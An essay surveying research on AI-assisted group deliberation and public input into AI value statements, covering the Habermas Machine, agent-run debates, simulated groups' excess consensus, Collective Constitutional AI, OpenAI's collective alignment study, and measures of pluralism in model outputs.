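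Tessler and colleagues suggest having the system ask a participant a clarifying question when its prediction of their preferences is uncertain. That seems well worth adding to a 15-minute session, but it won't help when the system assigns high confidence to a wrong prediction. To catch those cases, organizers could show members a few of the 60 drafts that the software discarded. If people in the minority often preferred a discarded draft to the four finalists and people in the majority rarely did, the predictor would be less accurate for the minority.

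## Does agreement reached through AI reflect changed minds?

A minority can approve a text that includes its reasons without anyone having changed their mind. Members of the minority may have found the other side convincing, but they may also have gone along with the majority, grown tired of objecting, or decided they could live with a text they disagree with.

### Four reasons to approve a text

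Persuasion means people change their view because of reasons or evidence. Conformity means they move toward a view because other people hold it. Fatigue leads them to approve a text to end the process. Tolerance means they keep their own view but accept the text as a fair statement for the group.

An approval score can look the same in all four cases, so organizers need other observations to tell them apart:

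| Reason for approval | What happens to the person's own view | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | It changes, and the person can say why | Ask again months later, and ask which reason mattered |
| Conformity | It may change only in public, or only while the group is in mind | Keep the arguments the same but vary how many people seem to hold each view |
| Fatigue | It stays the same | See whether tired people would also approve a text that leans the other way |
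| Tolerance | It stays the same, and the person will say so | Ask "Do you agree?" separately from "Can you accept this as the group's statement?" |

Asking people in private catches only some conformity, because someone who learns that four others disagree may sincerely start to doubt their own judgment.

*Beyond Polarization* (2026) suggests also checking whether people change places in the order of ratings. Suppose four people rate a policy 1, 3, 5 and 7. If their new ratings are 2, 3, 5 and 6, the order is unchanged and the extremes have moved inward, which fits conformity. If their new ratings are 5, 2, 6 and 3, the spread is the same, but the strongest opponent is now a supporter and the strongest supporter has doubts. That looks more like people responding to arguments. The check isn't conclusive, since one good argument can shift everyone's rating without changing the order, and careless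 answers can also change the order.

When a group has to make a decision, such as whether to close a road, it is often enough for members to accept the decision without believing in it. But if the text begins "We believe", it attributes to members who merely tolerate it a belief they don't hold.

### What changed in the Habermas Machine experiments

Participants in DeepMind's study rated their positions before and after each session. Tessler and colleagues measured division with a "group agreement" score, the percentage of members on one side minus the percentage on the other. A group split 80 to 20 scores 60, and an evenly split group scores 0.

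After using the machine, groups scored about 8 points higher on average. When one person in a group of five moves from the minority to the majority, the score rises by 40 points, so the average rise equals one such move in every five discussions. The shift was modest, but it often left no dissenters. In the first set of experiments, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

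People moved toward the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Minorities made up only 29% of their groups on average, so if everyone had been equally likely to switch sides, more people would have left the majority than joined it. People in the minority were therefore probably much more likely to switch than people in the majority.

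The best evidence against conformity as the explanation for this shift comes from an experiment in which 372 people read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. They could see how many people disagreed with them, yet group agreement did not change. If being outnumbered had caused the shift, it should have caused one here too. But these participants also wrote no critiques, so the lack of a shared statement may not be the only reason their views did not change.

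In DeepMind's virtual citizens' assembly, a representative sample of 200 people discussed the same nine questions in separate small groups. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. If people had only moved toward their own group's majority, support for a view that started at 39% should have fallen overall. Support for reducing the number of people in prison also rose, from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. This pattern fits persuasion better than conformity, although the analysis was exploratory and found some evidence of a common shift on only five of the nine questions.

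The machine might also have pushed people toward its own biases. Tessler and colleagues found no reliable link between how far its statements leaned toward a position and how many people moved to that position. But they measured the lean with the same rough text analysis they used for minority influence, which could easily miss a weak link.

Fatigue seems unlikely to explain the convergence. The people who only read opinions went through a comparable session without converging. In the experiment that withheld critiques from some of the machine's revisions, participants preferred the revisions that used the critiques, so they were paying attention to what they approved.

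Much of the agreement probably reflects tolerance of the group's statement rather than changed minds. In surveys after each discussion, participants said their view had moved closer to the group's 30.1% of the time and had not changed 60.3% of the time. Yet 66.6% of the time they chose the group's final statement over their original opinion as the best expression of their current view. The last two figures add up to 126.9%, so in at least 26.9% of cases people reported no change and still preferred the group's text. Some may have thought the AI had expressed their view better than they had, while others may have been accepting a reasonable compromise.

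In their follow-up paper, Tessler and colleagues report that participants "almost never felt unwanted pressure" to adopt a viewpoint and usually felt that they had influenced the outcome. They point out that people who never meet have less reason to say what others want to hear. These findings are reassuring about pressure that participants would notice, but people don't always notice what has influenced them.

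The effect may have little to do with AI. An exploratory analysis found that opinions converged to a similar degree when human mediators wrote the winning statement. Reading one text written to represent everyone's views may change people's minds in a way that reading five separate opinions does not.

### Whether the change lasts

Tessler and colleagues measured positions immediately before and after each session. Their article reports no later follow-up, so it doesn't show whether the shift lasted. The citizens' assembly met weekly for three weeks, so the researchers could fairly easily have repeated the first week's questions in the third.

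The best evidence on how long AI-induced opinion change lasts comes from one-to-one persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and skilled human persuaders try to change people's minds about British policies in text conversations. In a follow-up, 2,782 of the participants rated the policies again, typically 10 months after the conversation.

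AI conversations initially raised agreement by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic. By the follow-up, 1.9 points remained. The effect of the human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that a change lasting for months is hard to explain as people telling researchers what they want to hear. That seems right about the part that lasted, but the argument doesn't cover the roughly 85% of the AI's effect that faded.

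If the Habermas Machine's 8-point shift faded at the same rate, about 1 point would remain. The comparison is loose, because the persuaders argued for one side, while people using the machine write their own reasons and then respond to a compromise. That could make the change last longer, but nobody has shown that it does. A group that plans to publish its agreement as a lasting statement of values should at least ask its members again a few months later.

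Even a lasting change of mind may not be based on good reasons. In the persuasion experiments, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was making things up. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so one member's confident mistake could end up in a statement that persuades the other four.

### What dissent does for a group

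In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. Participants repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time, although people judging the lines alone hardly ever made a mistake. If just one actor gave the right answer, conformity fell by about three-quarters. It also fell sharply when participants wrote their answers privately.

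*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) notes that people who think they are in the minority tend to stay silent in group discussions. The Habermas Machine has an advantage here because it asks everyone to write an answer in private. But because the answers are private, two dissenters in a group of five never learn that they agree, and each then reads a statement that begins "We believe". Showing members how many people hold each view would let the two learn that someone else agrees, though it would also show a lone dissenter that nobody else does.

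Later research by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth showed that a minority that sticks to its view leads others to think about a problem more widely, even if the minority is wrong. In 2001 she and her colleagues compared sincere dissenters with devil's advocates, who are assigned to argue the other side, and found that the sincere dissenters did more to stimulate original thinking. Nemeth argued that role-play cannot easily reproduce the effect of someone who really believes an unpopular view and is willing to defend it.

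An AI that writes the opposing case is a kind of devil's advocate, so it may be a poor substitute for someone who actually disagrees. It can still be useful. The 2025 study tested a chatbot that added missing arguments to online discussions, and the range of arguments grew even when people knew the chatbot was an AI. But a wider range of arguments doesn't show that people took the new ones seriously.

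In a 2006 experiment, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested whether dissent improves group decisions. They asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. Each member had only part of the information, so a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling what its members knew. Groups whose members all started out favoring the same wrong candidate hardly ever chose the best one. Groups that started out divided did better, even when nobody initially favored the best candidate, and they did better still when somebody did.

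This gives some experimental support to Mill's defense of unpopular opinions. It also suggests that if a drafter quickly finds wording everyone can accept, the argument may end before members have shared what they know. This risk is greatest on factual questions, such as whether a road is damaging a reef. Questions of value may have no correct answer, but members can still have relevant experiences that nobody else has heard about.

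### Thinking before the discussion

An AI can also help people think without drafting anything. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or live facial recognition by the police.

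Before the discussion, participants spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked to a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they knew and how an opponent might reason, without trying to change their minds. Others answered similar questions in writing on their own. The rest watched an unrelated video. The human members of each group then held a live text discussion.

Discussion narrowed the gap between the most extreme opinions in a group under all three conditions. On a seven-point scale, the gap shrank by 0.56 points after the chatbot, 0.45 after solitary writing and 0.37 after the video. The chatbot groups converged the most, but Li and colleagues tested only whether opinions converged in each condition, not whether the differences between conditions could be due to chance.

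The timing of the changes is more informative:

| | Chatbot | Solitary writing | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Average change before the discussion (points) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average change from start to finish (points) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The chatbot seems to have changed when people reconsidered their views, but not how much. People in the chatbot condition did more of their rethinking before they met anyone, when there was no majority to conform to, but by the end they had moved no further overall than people in the other two conditions. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot did not steer people, and the average direction of change was also similar in all three conditions.

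In the video column, more than one person in six gave a different rating after watching seven minutes of irrelevant video, so some apparent changes of mind are just people answering the same question slightly differently. Without a comparison group, these changes would look like persuasion.

The chatbot also seems to have improved the arguments. A language model graded the discussions for qualities such as giving reasons and respecting counterarguments, and about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the typical video group. The improvement was mostly in groups whose members disagreed. Writing alone did not detectably improve the arguments, and it left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did, perhaps because they rehearsed the arguments for their own side.

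This design suits dissenters quite well, because the AI helps them prepare their case and then lets them argue it themselves. But the session took about 30 minutes, so the experiment did not test whether the changes lasted.

### When AI agents join the group

In a September 2026 experiment, *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, AI agents took part as ordinary group members. Groups of 24 played 40 rounds of a game in which random pairs described the same abstract shape and earned more money the more similar their descriptions were. The researchers varied the number of agents in each group. Participants knew their group might include agents, but not how many.

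| Share of AI agents | Similarity of final descriptions, compared with an all-human group |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8% higher |
| 33.3% | 23% lower |
| 50% | 15% lower |
| 75% | 4% higher |

Groups agreed strongly whether they had a few agents or a large majority of them, but they agreed on different descriptions. When there were a few agents, the agents adapted to the people, and the group settled on descriptions with words such as "rabbit" and "sit". When agents were a large majority, the people adapted to them, and the group settled on words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical".

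People in the mostly AI group were less likely to say that they agreed with the final description, even though they had converged on it. This is a clear case of conformity without conviction, which the game encouraged by paying people to match their partners. There seems to have been only one group for each proportion of AI agents, and the mostly AI group had just six humans, so the exact percentages matter much less than the general pattern. The task was also to describe a shape, which involves no values that anyone would mind giving up.

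In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026), the task was closer to politics than the shape game. Participants in networks of 25 chose and revised statements on a polarizing topic over eight rounds. Networks split evenly between people and AI agents ended up less polarized than all-human or all-AI networks, whereas an even split made agreement harder in the shape game. Gaubert and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and the two tasks were very different, so there is no general rule yet about how many agents are too many. But any report that a mixed group agreed should also include how many of its members were AI and how the human members answered on their own.

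### Simulated groups that agree too easily

Software that models people's opinions can also model their discussions. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) tested how realistic such discussions are. Shao took 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle and replaced each person with an AI agent that started from that person's answer.

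In the puzzle, people see four cards and choose which ones to turn over to test a rule, such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Many people get it wrong, and discussion doesn't always help.

About a fifth of the human participants never posted a message, which makes a fair comparison difficult. Shao therefore focused on the 45 human groups in which everyone posted. In 51.1% of these groups, all members ended with the same answer. The simulated groups did so 85.2% of the time with the model in its ordinary chat mode and 95.6% of the time in its reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the data, but another one, based on the answers people submitted in 98 groups, produced almost the same gap.

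Talking to one another caused most of the agreement in chat mode. Only 31% of the groups agreed when the agents could not see one another's messages, compared with 87% when they could. Seeing the messages also raised the share of groups that agreed on a wrong answer from about 5% to 32%. Only about a third of the agents in chat mode kept their assigned answer throughout the discussion. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with ordinary words such as "maple" and "lantern", the reasoning-mode groups still agreed almost every time, but 74% of them agreed on a wrong answer.

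Unlike a logic puzzle, a political question usually has no correct answer that can attract everyone. In a very small test, in which 20 people in five groups discussed AI in hiring, Shao found that agents gave up their opinions less readily than people did. But *DEBATE* (2025) also simulated discussions of opinion topics and found too much convergence. In 20 groups that human raters checked, disagreement in private opinions fell by 0.11 among people and by 0.33 among the agents that stood in for them. Simulated discussions therefore seem more likely to exaggerate agreement than to understate it, though this may depend on the topic and the model.

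Excess agreement in simulations is a serious problem for anyone who wants to draft a joint text from modeled people. Suppose an organizer simulates 100 groups and finds that 85 reach full agreement, when only 51 of the real groups would. At least 34 of the 85 agreements, or 40%, would then be false, each hiding at least one person who would have held out. Running more simulations would not help, because the errors are mostly in the same direction. In Shao's experiment, telling the agents to stay in role reduced the excess agreement, but reminding them of their original answer at every turn brought no further improvement.

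The Habermas Machine has less of this problem, because its modeled participants don't talk to one another or revise their views, and real people rank the final candidate texts. The risk is greater when AI agents discuss, compromise on and approve a text without the people they represent. Organizers could still use simulated discussions to find objections worth putting to real people, but they shouldn't count simulated approval as ratification.

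### Agreement while the users are away

Habermolt already works partly this way. Low and colleagues report that it had hosted 140 debates among 159 agents by May 2026. An agent can decide for itself whether it knows enough about its user to join a debate, so in principle a statement can win before any user has read it.

None of the four reasons for approval applies to a user who wasn't there. The winning statement shows at most what the agents predict their users would accept. If agents fall back on the model's usual answer, as the similarity of their opinions suggests, some of their agreement may come from that shared answer rather than from their users' views.

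A user might still change their mind after reading the winning statement, but this would be hard to detect on Habermolt. An edited opinion doesn't show whether the agent misrepresented the user or the user has since changed their mind. Low and colleagues suggest asking users which happened. This simple improvement would separate errors in representation from possible persuasion.

Editing an agent's memory affects what it contributes in the future, but the opinions it has already submitted to other debates stay the same until the user finds and changes each one. If a debate persuades someone, their agent's submissions to a dozen others could still state their old view. This rarely matters yet because few users revise anything, but it would matter a lot if a government or an AI developer started to rely on the results.

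Low and colleagues leave open whether delegated deliberation can change the people it represents. To find out, they could show a random half of the users a debate's winning statement and the main objections to it, then ask all users for their own views immediately and again some months later. They could also hold the platform's first real ratification vote by asking each user whether they accept the statement as the group's position.

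## Do jointly drafted value statements become uniform?

The agreements that Habermolt's agents reach have no important consequences yet, but two AI companies have asked the public to help write rules for their models. The results of those efforts help show whether jointly drafted value statements end up much the same.

Jointly drafted value statements could become uniform in two ways. Organizers may keep only the values that nearly everyone accepts, which removes contested values no matter who writes the text. Or a language model may write the text and fall back on the same ideas for every group. The cause matters because a better model would not change a rule that discards contested values.

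Selection alone can make very different groups look identical. Suppose the residents of two towns all share the same 50 values, but each town also argues about 50 others that nobody in the other town cares about. If both towns publish only what their residents agree on, they will publish the same text.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic trained its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge which of two answers is better. Anthropic's employees had compiled the list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had the American public write another constitution, then trained an experimental model on it.

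The organizers recruited 1,002 adults who matched the country by age, gender, income and geography, but accepted only people who had recently read about and discussed generative AI. Participants used Polis to vote on proposed rules and, after 30 votes, could add their own. The organizers supplied 21 starting statements. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful comments and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. The average participant voted on fewer than 40 statements.

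Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups, with 708 people in one and 386 in the other. (These figures add up to more than 1,002 because they come from the raw data, before the researchers removed invalid participants.) The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying its support in the two groups:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to get into the constitution, or roughly 85% support in each group if both groups liked it equally. A statement with 95% support in the larger group and 60% in the smaller one would score 0.57 and fail, even though about 83% of all participants agreed with it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule, but that understates the smaller group's power to block statements.

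The protection depends on which groups the software puts the objectors in, though. Suppose 10% of participants reject a statement that everyone else accepts. If the objectors are spread evenly across the two groups, the statement scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and passes. If they all belong to the smaller group, they make up about 28% of it, so the statement scores just under 0.72 and fails. The same number of objectors can therefore block a statement or be outvoted, depending on whether they also vote alike on other things.

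The rule also works in one direction only. A minority can keep a principle out but has no way of getting one in.

Huang and colleagues chose the 0.723 cutoff to match the length of Anthropic's own constitution, not because it marks a meaningful level of agreement. That constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the best-scoring public statements until they also had 95, partly to be sure that the training would work. The median statement scored 0.70, so more than half missed the cutoff, some only narrowly. A longer constitution would have included more disputed values.

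### The values that dropped out

*Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account of the project, lists some of the rejected statements. Four, including "AI should not give advice" and a statement that developers should not train AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion, failed because too few people agreed with them overall. Two others failed because the opinion groups disagreed about them: that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare.

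The organizers had written both of those opposing statements, which were among the 21 they supplied at the start. They had labeled eight of the 21 as potentially controversial. Only one of those eight, about conspiracy theories, has a close counterpart in the final text. The other seven concerned free speech, support for democracy, marginalized communities, historical injustices, non-Western perspectives, and the two sides of the dispute over liberty and the common good. About ten of the 13 statements without that label have a close counterpart.

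This is the clearest evidence that selection can make a statement of values more uniform. People merged and reworded the statements by hand, so a drafting model's tendencies can't explain the uniformity.

Moderation also removed some real disputes before they could affect the result. The moderators excluded a proposal that AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way of reporting anything. That is a fair technical reason, but people might still disagree strongly about whether an AI ought to report its users.

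Merging duplicates probably helped unusual ideas. If 50 people ask for honesty and one asks for creativity, keeping every version would give honesty far more weight in training. With merging, each idea that passes the vote becomes one principle. Anthropic says it is unsure whether it struck the right balance, because keeping the duplicates might have represented majority opinion better.

### What a reader could learn

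The finished constitution has 75 principles, such as "Choose the response that is most friendly" and "Choose the response that is least scary." Even after the filtering, it differed considerably from the constitution that Anthropic's employees compiled. About half of its concepts also appear in the employees' version, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity, on accessibility for disabled people, and on encouraging good behavior rather than forbidding bad behavior.

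Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) opens by describing the roughly 1,000 Americans who took part, but it lists the principles without vote counts. The list alone doesn't show which principles barely passed, or that there were two opinion groups that disagreed about liberty and the common good. A reader could easily conclude that Americans had no strong views on free speech for chatbots.

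Anthropic published the missing information elsewhere. Its account lists some of the rejected statements and shows how the opinion groups differed, and the full voting data are public. That is much better than most organizations would do, and the project as a whole didn't conceal the disagreement. But the list of rejected statements gives no vote figures, and Polis doesn't let people reply to one another, so even a reader with all the data would mostly have to guess why people voted as they did.

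Some of the disagreement also remains in the constitution as conflicts between principles. One principle is to answer "without filter", while another is to choose the answer that least promotes extreme beliefs. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. The public agreed to both principles but had no say in which takes priority.

The training had a slightly odd result. Huang and colleagues compared the new model's answers to opinion surveys with those of Americans from "very conservative" to "very liberal". The model was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group than one trained on Anthropic's constitution. They think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, probably as a result of the principles about impartiality. People on all sides had asked for balance, and they got a model that sounded a little less like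 any of them. (It also showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, so the public's principles did some good.)

### OpenAI's collective alignment exercise

*Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study by OpenAI, which already had a long document, the Model Spec, setting out how its models should behave. OpenAI showed about 1,000 people in 19 countries some difficult requests, each with four possible answers, instead of asking them for principles. Participants each ranked the answers to between 5 and 20 requests and explained their choices.

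A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed changes to the Model Spec, and another model did the same in a separate process. OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, deferred others and set some aside.

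OpenAI mostly did not address disagreement among participants. It says the work focused on "preferences that were shared across the crowd", and it lists such disagreement as a limitation it hopes to study later. It accepts that on some questions "no single default will satisfy everyone", and suggests that a future version could define several defaults for people with different values.

That is an honest account, but disagreement again favors the status quo, which in this case a company wrote. If half of the participants want a stricter rule on graphic content and half want a looser one, OpenAI has no shared preference to act on, so its existing rule stays in place.

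OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals or let them vote on whether to ratify them, and it admits that it may have misread their views. Its internal reviewers also considered risks that participants hadn't been asked to weigh, such as large-scale political manipulation. A company has good reasons to do that, but it means that even a preference most people shared could be rejected.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still described collective alignment as one of the feedback mechanisms the company was investing in.

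### How alike different models' answers are

A language model's own habits could make the texts it drafts even more uniform. To test this, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They used a sentence encoder to measure how similar the answers were.

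The models often gave similar answers to the same request. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8 out of 1. Different models' answers also resembled one another, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

If this holds for statements of values, an organizer worried about one model's habits couldn't fix much by switching to another. Habermolt agents running elsewhere wrote opinions just as alike as those of the platform's own agents, which supports the same conclusion.

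But the similarity scores exaggerate the problem. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two answers to the same request will share a topic and a format. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that two texts share 80% of their ideas. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains.

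Even the critics found the models quite repetitive. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. The rest contained many less common ideas, and the critics found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. This helps organizers, who can change a prompt but usually can't retrain a model.

Neither of these studies measured how much people repeat one another. Yang, Wenger and So (2026) did, in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, for two word-and-idea tasks and for Harry Potter fan fiction. They checked how many responses in one human sample had a close match in a second human sample, and how many had one in an equally large sample from a model. The second human sample had close matches for about 89% of the responses on each task. The models averaged 35% to 47%, depending on the task, and 50% to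 55% at a setting that makes their output more random.

The models fell furthest behind on responses unlike most other people's. Each model added to a pool helped less than the one before, and the pooled output never matched a single human sample. The test used five fairly small open models, so the exact figures may not apply to the best current ones, although the larger models tested had no consistent advantage.

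Metaphors and fan fiction are very different from values, and a consensus drafter works from people's opinions, which should make its output more varied. This is therefore weaker evidence of uniformity than the list of values that dropped out of the public constitution. It does suggest that a model that has to fill a gap will use something common.

Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each answer and compared them with scores from reward models and other automated judges. The scores matched the ratings noticeably less well for answers on which people disagreed. A preference predictor is a kind of reward model, so it may be least reliable on drafts that people disagree about, which are the ones where a minority needs accurate predictions.

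### How much of public opinion an answer covers

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured something closer to values. Each of 1,208 Americans answered three of 60 contested questions, on topics such as gun control. Participants wrote their own view, voted on other people's, and rated how well answers from eight models represented their perspective. Software grouped people by their votes, as Polis does. An answer counted as covering a viewpoint if the people who held that viewpoint rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

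A model's score is the average share of viewpoints that it covers. The gun control example had six viewpoints, so an answer that covered two of them would score 0.33, even if those two accounted for 66% of participants. The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it raised the score to 0.687, so nearly a third of viewpoints were missing from every model's answer.

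When Poole-Dayan and colleagues weighted each viewpoint by its number of supporters, seven of the eight models scored below 0.524, the score for covering only the largest viewpoint on every question. The answers often failed to satisfy the largest group too, so the study does not prove that models serve the majority and leave out minorities. The models also hadn't been told to represent everyone, whereas a consensus drafter would be.

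On questions where both political slant and viewpoint coverage were measured, the models that people judged less slanted tended to cover fewer viewpoints. The comparison included only seven models, so the pattern could be chance, but it is plausible because a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out most people's views. An organizer who checks a joint text only for political bias could miss these omissions.

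The habit also seems to depend on circumstances. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) found that models cover fewer perspectives once a user reveals their own belief, so organizers should probably keep their views out of the instructions. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* explains the less varied answers of trained models more favorably, attributing most of the change to models dropping poor answers and combining several views in one longer answer. If so, ten similar answers might each contain a decent range of opinion.

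Developers can also train models directly to cover the range of views people hold, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does. A model trained this way may learn to invent views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends two measures, the share of people's views that the model includes and the share of the model's views that people actually hold. If people hold five views and a model lists those five plus five that nobody holds, it scores 100% on the first measure and 50% on the second.

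### What to do with a value held by 10% of people

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, describes three alternatives to giving everyone the same answer, and these alternatives treat small minorities very differently. Suppose 10% of people believe the rejected statement "AI should not give advice", and someone asks a chatbot whether to quit their job.

| Approach | What the system does | What happens to the 10% view |
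|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Presents the whole range of reasonable views | The answer mentions it, if somebody has judged it reasonable |
| Steerable pluralism | Adopts a view when asked to | The chatbot declines to advise users who have chosen this view, and advises everyone else |
| Distributional pluralism | Varies its answers to match the population | About one answer in ten declines to give advice |

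Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of opinions considered acceptable in public debate. Under it, a view held by 10% of people has as much right to be mentioned as one held by 60%, but only if it falls inside the window. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is some evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. Someone has to judge whether 10% is a significant swath, and that person has a lot of power over whether the views of small minorities are included.

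Steering works well for this value, because people who don't want advice from a machine can avoid getting any, but it works badly for values about how the system treats other people. Someone who thinks no chatbot should write erotica for anybody won't be satisfied with one that refuses only their own requests. Models also differ greatly in the range of political positions they will express. *POW* (2025) mapped these positions and found that models covered from 1% to 53% of the map.

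Matching the population seems the worst option for a single chatbot. Someone who asks once has a 90% chance of not seeing the minority's view, and a chatbot that randomly refuses to give advice one time in ten would annoy everyone, including people who want it to refuse every time. Matching the population makes more sense for simulating a survey.

All three approaches could also shape a published statement of values. Showing the range of views would mean reporting the disagreement, steering would mean publishing several versions for people to choose from (much like OpenAI's idea of several defaults), and matching the population would mean giving views space in proportion to their support, with a word budget like the one in PROSE. For a value held by 10% of people, reporting the disagreement is probably best, since separate versions would split the minority from everyone else and a word budget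 would give it very little space.

### When one rule has to apply to everyone

Some rules have to be the same for everyone. A chatbot must either help a stranger make a weapon or refuse, and it would be absurd to let 10% of people opt out of the refusal. Many of the most important rules are of this kind. OpenAI says that public input is less likely to change the rules at the top of its Model Spec, which take priority over what users and other companies ask for.

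But adopting a single rule doesn't require publishing only one opinion. Anthropic could have trained the model on the same 75 principles and still printed each group's level of support beside every principle, with the rejected statements and their figures listed at the end. This would have taken little extra work because the voting data already existed.

Another reply, also supported by good evidence, is that the texts are uniform because people mostly agree. Huang and colleagues scored how divisive each statement was, from 0 (everyone votes the same way) to 1 (agreement and disagreement are equal). The median was 0.25, equivalent to a vote of 87.5% to 12.5%. Hardly anyone wants a chatbot that bullies people, for example, so a text that mentions no dispute about this isn't concealing one.

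Participants also largely agreed about how to handle their disagreements, which is a form of meta-consensus. Under the public constitution, the model should give information that "reflects all sides of a situation" and answers that acknowledge more than one correct view. This could protect people whose values didn't make it into the text, if the model presents their side instead of declining to answer.

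Still, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the agreement may not extend to particular cases. Both opinion groups could vote for "fair and impartial" while one thinks an impartial answer on gun control gives equal space to each side and the other thinks it follows the weight of the evidence. To find out, organizers could let people propose their own principles, as Anthropic did, then show each opinion group the same few answers, as OpenAI did, and ask which of them the principle requires.
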